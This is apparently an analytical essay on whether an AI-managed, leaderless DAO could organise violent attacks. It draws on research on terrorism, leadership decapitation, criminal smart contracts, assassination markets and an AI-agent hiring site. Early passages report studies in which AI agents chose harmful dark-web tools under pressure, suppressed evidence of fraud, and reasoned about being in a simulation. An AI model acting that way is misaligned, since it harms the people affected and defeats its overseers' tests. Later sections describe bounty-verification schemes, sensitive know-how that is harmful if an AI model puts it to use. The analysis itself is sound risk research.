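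The experiments have three phases. In a simulated supply chain, ordinary coordination failures between agents pushed businesses into loss, and bankruptcies were common. Hollbeck and colleagues then examined which tools an agent in financial trouble would use to recover. Pressure to make up the losses could change which tools it picked and how often, and it often chose harmful ones, such as activity on the dark web. The final phase tested how readily agents that operate a web browser would complete a purchase at a simulated checkout when the page hid its illicit context.

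The design combines two problems that researchers often study separately. Nobody has to give the agent a criminal goal, because an ordinary instruction and a run of bad results give it a motive. The checkout phase measures something different, because an agent that completes a purchase without realising it is illegal has not chosen to commit a crime. It is in much the same position as Krook's unsuspecting worker. Results from the abliterated models are mainly relevant to what a criminal could do with a modified model, since most ordinary users will have agents that still refuse some requests.

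Other simulations suggest that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the model. Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) reported about 180 crimes in a society run by Grok, while Claude's was the safest. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) tested whether 16 models would put a company's interests ahead of the law or human well-being. Most suppressed evidence of fraud and harm, but some resisted. A finding about AI agents in general may therefore be wrong for a particular agent.

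Models may also behave differently because they recognise a simulation. Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason not to pay them. An agent that reasons this way might treat real customers better. Conversely, a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested might behave worse in real use.

An experiment like *Claude Coke* can show that an agent will choose a harmful option within reach. In the real world, the agent would also have to find a seller, avoid being cheated and escape the notice of its owner, its bank and the police. A struggling business has a reason to sell illegal goods but no obvious reason to attack anyone. The experiments therefore give some support to the first part of Marino and Juels's story, in which an order to make money leads to fraud, but none to the later part, in which the agent offers a bounty for murder.

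## The case that leaderless organisations make weak attackers

Sceptics give two reasons to doubt that the hypothetical organisation would be an effective attacker. The first is that a DAO is a poor tool for organising a crime, even with an AI agent in charge. The second is that leaderless groups are hard to destroy but bad at large attacks. Because the organisation is designed to have no leader, it might be a weak attacker even if the DAO worked perfectly as a tool.

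### Plotting on a public ledger

In January 2024 the magazine Wired warned that DAOs were becoming gathering grounds for "dangerous groups". Byrne (2024) replied the same week in *DAOs Are Not the Next Home for Online Extremism*, published on the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, that Wired had misunderstood what DAOs do and are useful for.

Earlier research by GNET (2022), a network that studies extremists' use of technology, collected evidence of right-wing extremists and Islamic State experimenting with the decentralised web, in which no single company hosts the content. It identified storage as a major risk because nobody could easily remove the material, but described the decentralised web as "more of an idea than a reality" for most people. These experiments are weak evidence of any interest in DAOs, because keeping propaganda online doesn't require getting other people to act, as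 organising an attack does.

The way DAOs work gives Byrne's complaint considerable support. On a public blockchain, anyone can inspect a contract's code, its balance and every payment it has made. If a contract offered money for an attack, the police and the intended victim could read the terms as easily as a recruit could, and the payments would leave a permanent trail for investigators. Token holders often argue about proposals on open forums before they vote, and anyone who buys a token, including an undercover officer, can usually take part.

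A DAO's direct powers are also narrow. A vote can transfer tokens on a ledger, but someone still has to drive a van or write a program. Lawful DAOs rely on working institutions to act in the physical world. ConstitutionDAO, for example, could bid for a copy of the US Constitution because an auction house was willing to deal with it. A hostile DAO could still transfer tokens, but it would lack that kind of institutional cooperation.

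Those who think the threat is realistic can answer some of this. Publicity ruins a secret plot, but someone who offers a bounty wants people to read it, and donors to the sabotage fund that Ben Garfinkel imagined would not need to discuss anything on a forum. Openness is therefore a better objection to Wired's picture of extremists gathering in a DAO than to a fund that pays strangers. Openness is most damaging to a DAO whose members vote on each step of a long project.

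### Duties that nobody can write down

Ben Garfinkel, who supplied the best mechanism for the case that the threat is realistic, also raised an objection that would apply even if nobody were watching the DAO. Many economists hold that people form companies largely because they cannot write contracts that cover every case, and so need managers to fill the gaps. Members of a DAO that relied on smart contracts for everything might have to draw up terms for each email they sent one another, which nobody at a company has to do.

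Code makes the problem worse because a smart contract does only what its code specifies, so its programmers have to think of everything at the start. People who sign an ordinary contract can leave parts of it vague, because they can renegotiate later and a judge can work out what they obviously meant. Garfinkel mentions computational law, a field that has long tried to turn laws and contracts into programs. This seems feasible in some areas, such as electronic commerce, but legal judgement often depends on analogies with earlier cases, which are very hard to program. Programmers can prove mathematically that a smart contract has certain properties, but not that all its decisions will match common sense.

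Organisations also depend on unwritten norms of cooperation, which economists call "relational contracts". For example, colleagues warn one another of problems. Garfinkel guesses that successful DAOs will still rest mostly on such norms. Members of a grant-making DAO can develop them over years of working together, but hired strangers who do one job and disappear have much less reason to. They could deliver exactly what a contract specifies, knowing that it will be useless to the next worker, and still collect the full fee.

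Smart contracts also bring risks. Thieves may steal the keys to a wallet or threaten its owner, the cryptocurrency may lose its value, and an outside report that the contract relies on may be wrong. Unlike lawful users, criminals cannot ask the police for help with theft or threats, so they would lose part of the saving that made smart contracts attractive to them.

An AI manager solves much of the problem of incomplete contracts because it can interpret a loosely worded instruction and renegotiate a fee, so nobody has to foresee every case. AI agents' rapid progress on freelance projects suggests that they can already interpret many ordinary briefs. Incomplete contracts were a much stronger objection in 2021, when the realistic options were fixed code and a vote.

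An AI manager does less to meet the need for norms. People usually go beyond their written duties for those they expect to deal with again, or whose opinion they value. An AI manager could keep the same workers for many jobs and build a reputation as a fair employer. But workers who stay learn more about the plan and about one another, and the organisation starts to resemble an ordinary gang led by an AI. The manager would have to choose between loyal workers who could reveal a lot and strangers who know little but are less committed.

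### Leaderless resistance in theory and in practice

Leaderless resistance is the closest real precedent for an attacker with nobody in command. Its origins are disputed. Ulius Amoss wrote about it in the 1950s, but *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a history of the concept in the United States, links it to the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s, and its leader Joseph Tommasi. According to the same history, Louis Beam defined the concept comprehensively in 1992.

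Simson Garfinkel (not the Garfinkel who wrote about DAOs) examines Beam's reasoning and its results in *Leaderless resistance today* (2003). Beam argued that a hierarchy endangers its members because surveillance and informers can expose the whole chain of command. He thought separate cells could act without orders because their members shared a philosophy and would "generally react to given situations in similar ways".

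Beam relied on shared belief to coordinate attackers without a commander, whereas the hypothetical organisation would rely on payment, so the record of leaderless resistance is an imperfect guide. Money might attract skilled people who do not care about the cause, which Beam's cells could not do. But such people cannot guess what their unseen colleagues will do next, so somebody or something has to tell them.

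Simson Garfinkel reserves the term "leaderless resistance" for groups that use cells and have no two-way links of command. He accepts that such groups resist informers very well, but he calls adopting the strategy "an admission of failure", a last attempt to continue a struggle against overwhelming opposition. Political change requires people to organise and make decisions, and a leaderless movement has no means of doing either. News coverage is a crude substitute, because sympathisers copy the attacks that attract attention and forget the ones that fail.

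Garfinkel's two main cases support different conclusions. The Earth Liberation Front, a federation of anonymous environmentalist cells, claimed the 1998 fires that destroyed $12 million of property at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, so cells with no commander can evidently do serious damage. But Garfinkel attributes much of the movement's success to its press officers, who gave scattered crimes a common name and purpose. Its guidelines also called for every precaution against harming people or animals, so we can't tell from its record how deadly such cells would be if they wanted to kill.

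The other case is Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. By July 2001, bankers had closed all the company's commercial accounts because they feared the activists, and the British government had to provide one. The campaign described itself as a popular movement without official members, but Garfinkel concludes that it was a clandestine organisation. Somebody arranged the theft of confidential documents, controlled the websites and sent out the times and places of protests. The campaign's success is therefore evidence that coordination helps, though an AI agent could easily do some of that work, such as running a mailing list.

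The hacker collective Anonymous shows how hard it is to have no important members. *The Cyber Collective Threat* (Sterling, 2017), an undergraduate policy brief, describes the collective's influential members as "catalysts" who start an operation and then return to being ordinary participants. One of them, known as Sabu, affected many operations without giving orders, and also became an FBI informant. Sterling thought a terrorist version of Anonymous would be resilient and would encourage more attacks by individuals, but accepted that decentralised networks lack the command and control for large-scale operations.

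### Sageman against Hoffman

The best-known argument about leaderless terrorism began in 2008. Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in his book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat now came "from the bottom up", from radicalised people who met and plotted in their own neighbourhoods and online, rather than from al-Qaeda as an organisation. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, replied that al-Qaeda was "alive, well, resurgent" (*Bruce Hoffman and the Feud over Terrorism*, Columbia University Press, 2008).

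Hoffman and Sageman disagreed partly about how attacks work. According to a 2009 account by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, Hoffman thought the most dangerous groups had a centre and a periphery. Leaders and the best-trained cells stay in a safe haven. Support cells in the target country send them money and information, then help the attackers get in and out. The groups Sageman described train themselves from material on the internet, and plan and attack where they live.

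Some of the evidence favoured Hoffman. Bergen (2008), in *Al Qaeda in Iraq*, reported that a large collection of the group's videos and memos, obtained by CNN, showed that it was highly organised. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, questioned Sageman's claim that the internet was changing how terrorists deal with one another. But files from an insurgency in Iraq could not establish what self-starting groups in Europe or America were doing, and a study published by the National Institute of Justice in 2005 had found evidence for both models.

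Hoffman and Sageman both saw limits to what leaderless attackers could do, and for the hostile DAO this agreement matters more than their dispute. Hoffman thought the most dangerous attackers had a central leadership. Sageman, the scholar most associated with leaderless terrorism, thought leaderless attackers were now the main problem, but he did not think them very capable or expect them to carry out complex operations. Adam Elkus, in a summary quoted by the book's publisher, Penn Press, described them as "wannabes", unpredictable and dangerous but "largely incapable of carrying out major attacks".

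Someone who believes the threat is realistic could fairly reply that Sageman's groups lacked the money and expert help that a DAO and an AI agent are supposed to provide. But money is easier to supply than expert help, and it does not give a group the training, safe havens and support cells that Hoffman considered so important.

### What groups lose with their leaders

The believers' first premise is that a government can cripple a violent group by removing its leaders. Three political scientists have tested this on large collections of cases and reached different conclusions.

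Bryan Price's results are the most favourable to the premise. He studied 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, and 204 occasions on which a government captured or killed a group's top leader. Using a method from medical research, he compared how long groups lasted depending on whether they had lost a leader this way. Those that had were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not.

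Losing a leader was most dangerous for young groups. The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups* (2012), Price's own summary, reports that a group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect halved within ten years and may have vanished after about twenty. A new group therefore gains the most from having no leader to lose, which supports the case that a hostile DAO could be effective.

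Price also found no evidence for the old estimate that 90% of terrorist groups fail within a year. The 131 groups in his study that ended had lasted about fourteen years on average. He counted only groups with at least four violent attacks, one of them fatal, so he left out many that failed early. Even so, groups that have leaders and survive their first attacks are often less fragile than the believers' argument implies.

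In *Does Decapitation Work* (2012), Johnston objected that most earlier research could not establish cause and effect. A study that looks only at groups whose leaders were removed has nothing to compare them with. Johnston examined counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003 and compared successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones, on the assumption that a group whose leader narrowly escapes is otherwise much like one whose leader does not. He found that removing a leader made governments more likely to win and wars more likely to end, and reduced the number and intensity of insurgent attacks.

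Jenna Jordan is the leading sceptic about removing leaders. Her 2009 study covered 298 incidents from 1945 onwards, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, and she too found little if any effect on groups more than twenty years old. For a book published in 2019, she assembled over 1,000 incidents involving 180 groups. According to the NDU Press (2023) review of the book, she concluded that removing leaders sometimes works but is unlikely to have much effect on organisations like Islamic State, al-Qaeda or Hamas. Hamas's leadership had survived 81 such incidents.

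The three studies differ partly because they address different questions. Price measured whether groups ended, while Johnston measured how wars went and included insurgents who did not target civilians. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, pointed out that only about 30% of Price's groups ended within two years of losing a leader. If a group collapses ten years later, something else may be responsible. *Decapitation Nation*, a review of the literature, treats the value of these tactics as unresolved. A reasonable reading is that losing a leader often hurts a young group and seldom destroys an old, well-established one.

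The case for the threat depends on leaders mattering mainly because they make promises credible, but Price gives different reasons. Leaders of violent groups have to inspire people to overcome their reluctance to use violence, and they have to explain an abstract cause. Secrecy also discourages them from writing down how the group works, so a successor has little to go on. Price also found that a group was more likely to end after any change of leader, including a resignation or a natural death. This suggests that the harm comes not only from police pressure but also from losing something useful that the leader did. A group that never had a leader would have to manage without it from the start.

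Jordan disputes part of this account. She points out that terrorist leaders can also appeal to self-interest, sometimes with money, and that many groups do write down procedures, as al-Qaeda in Iraq did. If she is right, a smart contract could take over more of a leader's work than Price's theory allows. But her own explanation of why groups survive makes the threat look less realistic. According to the Texas National Security Review (2021) roundtable on her book, groups draw their resilience from bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. Code could do some of a bureaucracy's work, such as keeping records and running payroll, but it would not lead the public to shelter hired strangers, who need not share any ideology.

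Price's comparison with drug cartels gives another reason to doubt how much an organisation gains by having no leader. Removing cartel bosses has done little to reduce drug smuggling into the United States, because the profits keep attracting people willing to take over. An organisation that hires people for money is more like a cartel than a religious sect. If it can replace its managers as easily as a cartel does, it gains less by having none, and it might do better with a competent boss and a succession plan.

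Johnston and Jordan also disagree about whether losing a leader can strengthen a group by forcing it to decentralise. Johnston argues that scattered cells find it harder to communicate and move around, so they cannot organise the large-scale action that sophisticated attacks need. Jordan replies that groups that were already decentralised cope better with losing a leader. Both may be right, since a structure that helps a group survive can still limit what it can do.

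### How much damage small groups can do

People without an organisation can still be dangerous. Timothy McVeigh and a very small circle of helpers killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, though historians disagree about whether the attack counts as leaderless resistance. Anders Breivik, acting alone, killed 77 in Norway in 2011. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, which needed a large organisation, killed almost 3,000.

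These extreme cases show that one or two people can kill on a large scale when the whole plan is within their own abilities, though they cannot show how deadly an average attacker of either kind is. In the hypothetical organisation, by contrast, workers would build and program separate parts of a system and depend on people they had never met, which is the kind of coordination that leaderless groups find hardest.

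The most relevant recent assessment is *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian. They expect AI to reinforce existing trends, including decentralisation and attacks by individuals, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism.

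The argument begins with terrorists' caution about technology. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the group, while familiar methods work well enough. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups usually adopt technology once it is cheap and widespread, as Islamic State did with social media. On this view, they would adopt DAOs and AI managers only after other people had made them routine.

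AI helps inexperienced attackers. An Indian charge sheet reportedly accuses the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi of consulting YouTube and ChatGPT about making a weapon. But many attacks fail because the attackers panic, lack experience or cannot manage the logistics, and better information does not solve these problems. Advanced operations tend to need trust, coordination, secrecy, money and practical experience. Byman and Subrahmanian conclude that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure", and they predict a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers rather than a large increase in sophisticated attacks.

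This is a strong argument about how existing terrorist groups will behave in the next few years. It is weaker against a hypothetical attacker coordinated by a DAO, because Byman and Subrahmanian do not consider DAOs or examine whether an AI agent that hires and manages workers could replace organisational infrastructure. They also accept that AI may let smaller groups do work that once required larger organisations. Their caution about whether terrorists will adopt new technology would not apply to a wealthy hobbyist or a state that wanted to hide its involvement.

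### Looking for a real case

In December 2026, a general web search on DAOs and extremism found no attack that a DAO had organised. Such a search could easily miss a case recorded only in court files or a specialist database, so the result is provisional.

Even if a thorough search found no attacks organised by DAOs, it could not rule out a low rate of them, because the first famous DAO dates from 2016 and the record covers only about ten years. Suppose that such attacks happened at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that somebody recognised every one. The chance of seeing none in ten years would be e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3. Ten years without an attack would therefore be good evidence against a rate above three a decade, but poor evidence against a rate of one every 25 years, since at that rate about two decades in three would pass without an attack.

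The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. As late as October 2025, AI agents failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so for most of those ten years no agent could have done much. The period is better evidence about DAOs that depend on fixed code or token holders' votes, which have been available throughout to anyone with a grievance and some money. Armed groups were already experimenting with cryptocurrency when the period began.

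The absence of attacks also does not show why nobody carried one out. People may have tried and failed to make the scheme work, or violent groups may never have tried because they had leaders they trusted and weapons that were easier to use. The second explanation fits the caution that Byman and Subrahmanian describe. If it is correct, we still do not know what a determined and well-funded attempt could achieve.

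A contract that openly offered a bounty and paid it after an attack would leave a public record of the offer and the payment, so the lack of a known example is fairly good evidence that this has not happened. But if a DAO secretly financed a single gunman, the statistics might record him as a lone attacker.

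## Whether a contract can tell that an attack happened and who did it

Unlike an employer, who can usually see which worker finished a job, a smart contract cannot detect on its own whether an attack happened or who carried it out. Before it releases a reward, a person or another system has to report that the attack took place and link it to one of the anonymous people claiming the money.

### A sealed clue and an automated judge

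*The Ring of Gyges* (2016), by Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi, is the founding paper on criminal smart contracts, and Ben Garfinkel relied on it for his account of commitment costs. It described contracts that would reward the theft of cryptographic keys, leaks of confidential information, and physical crimes including murder. It also set a standard for them called commission-fairness: the payer cannot avoid paying for a crime that someone has committed, and nobody can collect for a crime they have not committed. Code can stop the payer from backing out by locking up the money, but excluding impostors is harder because it requires a way to recognise the real perpetrator.

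For physical crimes, the proposed solution is a "calling card", a distinctive detail that only the perpetrator could know beforehand. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the 2026 survey that Juels co-edited, illustrates it with a contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. A claimant who plans to attach a giant red balloon first submits the words "red balloon" to the contract in a sealed form that nobody else can read and the claimant cannot change. After the news reports the balloon, the claimant unseals the words. If they match the reports, the claimant probably did it, or at least knew of the plan.

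A smart contract cannot compare the clue with news reports itself, because they are not written in a format it can process. The survey proposes using a language model for this. The contract would query the model through an oracle to check whether a red balloon features in recent news about vandalism at the monument, and would pay if the answer was yes. Language models are now good at questions like this, so the comparison is no longer a serious obstacle for a widely reported event.

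The model's verdict is based only on the reports, and the oracle cannot guarantee that they are true. A bounty on a famous monument would in effect depend on the accuracy of newspapers.

### How the judging could fail

The balloon is close to the easiest case, because it is a strange object in a famous place full of cameras. Other crimes are harder to verify. Detectives often hold back details so that they can test confessions, and if they withheld the calling card, a genuine claimant would lose the reward. Reports or the terms of the contract may also be wrong or vague. BreakerMag's *The Hype, the Horror, and the Letdown of Prediction Market Augur* gives a harmless example from Augur, a betting platform that runs on smart contracts. Users could bet on whether the weather in Paris would be "good" for the Bastille Day parade, which nobody could really settle.

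Rival claims are another difficulty. An accomplice, or a friend who had heard about the balloon, could submit the same clue, and the contract would have no evidence of which of them had climbed the monument. People with no connection to the crime could also submit guesses in the hope that one would match.

How accurate the judge would have to be depends on how much less a false claim costs than a real attack. Suppose that a real attack costs the attacker *C*, counting the risk of prison, while a false claim costs only *c*. The judge accepts genuine claims with probability *a* and false ones with probability *b*. With a reward *R*, a real attack is profitable only if *aR* > *C*, but false claims are profitable whenever *bR* > *c*. A reward can therefore attract attackers without attracting fraudsters only if *b* is below *ac*/*C*. If *a* is 0.9, a real attack costs $50,000 and a false claim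 costs $50, the judge can accept no more than about one false claim in 1,100.

Jim Bell saw this problem in *Assassination Politics*. He wanted everyone who predicted a death to attach enough digital cash to make random guessing unprofitable, which amounts to raising *c*. But a deposit also deters real attackers, who would have to pay in advance and could lose the money if the judge made a mistake.

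A commercial language model acting as judge might refuse to answer if it recognised the purpose of the question, although someone could set up a rogue oracle that would answer. A dishonest judge is a bigger problem, because whoever controls the report decides who is paid. This has happened on a lawful market. In March 2025, users of the prediction market Polymarket had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump. Holders of a separate token, who settle Polymarket's disputed bets by vote, ruled that Ukraine had agreed when it had not. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes, and Polymarket gave no refunds. A cheated saboteur could not complain publicly or consult a lawyer, as Polymarket's customers could.

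### Assassination markets

Bell's scheme would pay whoever predicted the date of the murder, on the assumption that the killer is best placed to predict it, so it would not need to establish who committed the murder. It would also pay a lucky guesser or anyone who had overheard the plan. Bell never ran such a market. After American tax agents raided his home in 1997, he pleaded guilty to obstructing them and using a false Social Security number, and a court sentenced him to eleven months in prison. He later received about ten years for intimidating and stalking federal agents.

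In 2013 a self-described crypto-anarchist opened a website called Assassination Market, using the anonymity software Tor to hide its location. It collected bitcoin bounties on public figures including Barack Obama, the American central banker Ben Bernanke and the Swedish politician Beatrice Ask. A Vice headline put the bounty on Bernanke at $75,000. All three were still alive in November 2026. The site seemed to be defunct by 2015, and in 2018 somebody cashed out the bitcoins, which were by then worth several times as much. A smart contract would arguably have prevented the cash-out, since it would have held the money itself instead of leaving it with the site's operator.

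Augur came closer to that design. It launched on Ethereum in July 2018, and within two weeks users had opened markets on whether particular politicians, entrepreneurs and celebrities would die. CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* reported that some markets covered only killings, while others concerned mass shootings and terrorist attacks. Someone who wanted a person dead could bet heavily on that person's survival, and a killer could take the other side.

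Holders of Augur's token, REP, rather than a company, reported what had happened and lost money if they misreported it. They could declare a market "invalid", so that the killer would collect no winnings. If they could not agree, Augur might split into two platforms, one of which tolerated death markets. Augur's developers had just given up their power to shut the system down, so the holders' vote was the main safeguard left. A contract with no owner still depends on people's judgement, since the holders could have refused to reward a murder even if they were certain it had happened.

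The death markets held very little money. CoinDesk counted nearly $1.5 million on more than 600 Augur markets of all kinds. According to *Betting On Death*, an article on CryptoCoin.News, the largest death market, on the actress Betty White, held $147.19. The only other one with any bets had $4.22 on Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. Vice found dozens of trades on whether Trump would die that year, but few or none in most of the other death pools. Reason traced the alarm about Trump to one person, who had apparently placed the bet for fun after a discussion on Twitter. The markets were also less anonymous than they looked. The person who set up one of them had used money from an account at Binance, a large exchange, and a source close to Augur told CoinDesk that the authorities could almost certainly identify that person.

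None of these markets is known to have led to a killing, so no judge ever had to decide whether to reward one. Their record is therefore better evidence that few people wanted to take part than that verification fails. A $147 bounty is too small to show whether people would take part, but the $75,000 bounty on Bernanke was substantial, and it attracted no known serious attempt on his life.

### Murder for hire

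Websites that claim to sell killings directly have taken far more money. The best documented is Besa Mafia, whose operators posed as an Albanian gang. Messages that a hacker leaked in 2016 showed that the site was a fraud. The operators took customers' bitcoins, made up excuses for delays, asked for more money and never sent a killer.

Several customers went to prison. Stephen Allwine, a computer specialist in Minnesota, paid the site at least $6,000 in bitcoin to have his wife killed. When nothing happened, he shot her himself in November 2016 and received a life sentence. Ronald Ilg, a doctor in Washington State, sent over $60,000 in bitcoin to dark-web sites in 2021 to have a former colleague assaulted and his estranged wife kidnapped. Nobody carried out either order, but he received an eight-year sentence.

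The customers of these frauds lost their money because they paid in advance. Believers can reasonably argue that a contract would have protected them by holding the fee until somebody confirmed the crime. But the contract would only have moved the opportunity to cheat from people who falsely promised a murder to people who falsely claimed to have committed one.

Ross Ulbricht, who ran the dark-web drug market Silk Road, accepted false proof of a killing even though he was an experienced criminal employer with a strong interest in the truth. According to American court records, he paid $80,000 in 2013 to have an employee killed. The supposed killer was an undercover federal agent, who sent him staged photographs of the body. Ulbricht also paid $650,000 in bitcoin for five further murders, and investigators found no evidence that any of them had happened. No court tried him for murder for hire,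 but the judge who sentenced him for running the market took the payments into account. Image generators have since made fake photographs of a killing much easier to produce.

A calling card that had to match independent news reports would have been harder to fake than a photograph. It would also have limited the scheme to crimes that journalists report accurately.

### Death on regulated markets

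Prediction markets have since become a $40 billion industry, and the old worry has returned with much larger sums at stake. In 2025, false rumours about Trump's health set off a rush of bets on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and the odds that Vice President JD Vance would become president by the end of the year rose to 15%. Fortune reported that commentators had accused Kalshi and Polymarket of running "assassination markets", but said the charge might be overblown. White, in *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise*, objected to contracts on whether Trump would be "out as president". Such contracts let people bet indirectly on his death, although a president can also leave office by resigning.

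In February 2026 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died during American-led attacks on the country. People had bet millions of dollars on his death, according to Northeastern University, which also described bets on war with Iran and on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Khamenei's case suggests that a famous person's violent death is easy to confirm, because news outlets around the world report it. But a correct bet reveals little about who was responsible, since a gambler with a good guess, an official with inside information and a participant in the attack could all have made the same bet.

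The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has had a rule against such contracts since 2011. The law firm Cahill notes that the rule banned five categories without defining them, so nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. The CFTC withdrew one proposed revision in February 2026, published another in June and approved a final version on 4 December.

EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) lists the categories of contract subject to review as unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming. The new rule does not automatically ban all such contracts. The CFTC can block those it finds contrary to the public interest, and it expects to find this in the overwhelming majority of cases where a contract settles directly on terrorism, assassination or war. It also considers whether an exchange can settle the contract reliably.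 If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the 90-day review, the contract may stay on the market. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a separate rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with a new reporting system from 29 January 2027.

These rules make it harder for a killer to profit anonymously on a large, liquid market. They have much less effect on an anonymous contract that isn't registered with the CFTC. An organiser who moves there gives up the millions of dollars that ordinary gamblers bring, and has to raise most of the reward from donors.

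### Work that never reaches the news

The discussion so far covers only a finished attack by someone who can claim the whole reward. The hypothetical organisation would also have to pay for software, parts and assembly, perhaps months before any attack. News reports would not show whether a stranger had delivered a component that fits, and a calling card cannot help when there is no public event to match it with.

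One way round this is to pay only for the final result. *Bet and Attack* (Motaqy, Almashaqbeh and colleagues, 2020) extends criminal smart contracts to joint attacks on online services by tying participants' rewards to the overall outcome, because measuring each participant's contribution to an attack on a real-world target could be infeasible. This is a significant concession in a paper meant to show that criminal contracts can support joint attacks.

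Motaqy and colleagues' proof that participants would cooperate assumes that the oracle is honest, always available and able to measure the result. These assumptions are plausible for an online service, since anyone with an internet connection can check whether a website responds. They also acknowledge that the target could read the public contract and prepare its defences, which would make the attack more expensive.

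Payment by results works much less well for a project that takes months. A machinist who made a perfect part would earn nothing if a programmer failed or the police seized the finished device. Few skilled people would accept those terms from strangers unless the fee was very large, and a larger fee gives impostors more reason to claim it.

The organisation could instead check each piece of work as it arrives. Software is the most promising case, because a program can test another program automatically, and an AI agent that writes good code can also review it. But tests, like incomplete contracts, cover only what their writers thought of. A program may pass every test and still fail on the actual machine, or contain a flaw that its programmer hid on purpose.

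Physical parts are harder to check from a distance. An agent could ask for photographs and measurements, but they would come from the person who wants the money. An inspector could examine the part in person, but would need to be competent and honest, and would know where the part was and what it looked like, which the police would want to learn. The next worker in the chain could report whether the part fits, but a worker who has made a mistake has a good reason to blame the part.

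An undercover officer could exploit these weaknesses by supplying a part that looked right but did not work. This would damage the project, and the officer would still collect the fee. If the defect appeared only during final assembly, the organisation might not be able to tell sabotage from incompetence.

A wealthy organisation could tolerate some fraud, as online shops do. It could also give more work to people who had delivered before. Online markets depend heavily on such reputations, and a worker can build one under a pseudonym. However, a reputation requires a record of past jobs, which investigators can try to connect to one person.

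## Whether strangers take the work and keep quiet

An organisation that could reliably confirm finished work would still have to find people willing to do it, and any of them could go to the police. Nobody has documented a DAO recruiting for an attack, so the evidence has to come from similar kinds of hiring. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a public website, mostly for small errands. Russian intelligence services and European criminal gangs use messaging apps to hire strangers for arson, sabotage and murder. The website is better evidence of how well an automated employer can recruit, but what strangers will do for money is easier to judge from the criminal cases.

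### A website where AI agents hire people

Two software developers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched the marketplace RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). A person or an AI agent posts a job and a price, people apply, and the site holds the money until whoever posted the job approves proof of the work.

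*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 job posts that the site's public data feed returned on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through what the paper calls programmatic channels, with 52 from the site's API (an interface for other software) and 47 from the Model Context Protocol (a standard that connects AI agents to outside services). The other 204 came through the ordinary website.

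A programmatic post need not come from an AI, since a person can write a short script that posts jobs, or approve everything an agent sends. But an agent operating a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor, so the count of 99 may miss some automated posts. Mehta and Deshkumar found good signs of automation in some accounts. One posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. These signs suggest that software wrote and sent the posts, but not that it chose their purpose. Workers had no way to tell whether a post was automated, because the site labelled the employer "human" on 300 of the 303 posts.

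Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive posts into six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
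| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

None of the six kinds is violence, and Mehta and Deshkumar describe no post asking for it. "Reconnaissance" covers some innocent-looking jobs, including one to bring a cold drink to a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. The most worrying post asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them. The lack of violent posts is weak evidence of what the site's users would agree to, because a public website run by a named company is a poor place to advertise for an attacker.

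The median offer across all the posts was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about $1 million. The paper's summary presents this as the median price of abuse, but four of the six kinds of abuse typically paid less.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules to catch signs such as requests to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 posts, and the researchers judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless. But the six kinds in their breakdown add up to only 35, so at least 16 abusive posts are missing from it. The rules would probably do worse on new posts, because the researchers tested them on posts they had already read and labelled. They accept that a careful criminal could avoid the rules by rewording a post. Such screening is therefore a reasonable defence against careless fraud but a weak one against an employer that can rewrite its advertisement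 many times.

The site does not seem unusually bad for an online job market. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse.

### Many applicants, few finished jobs

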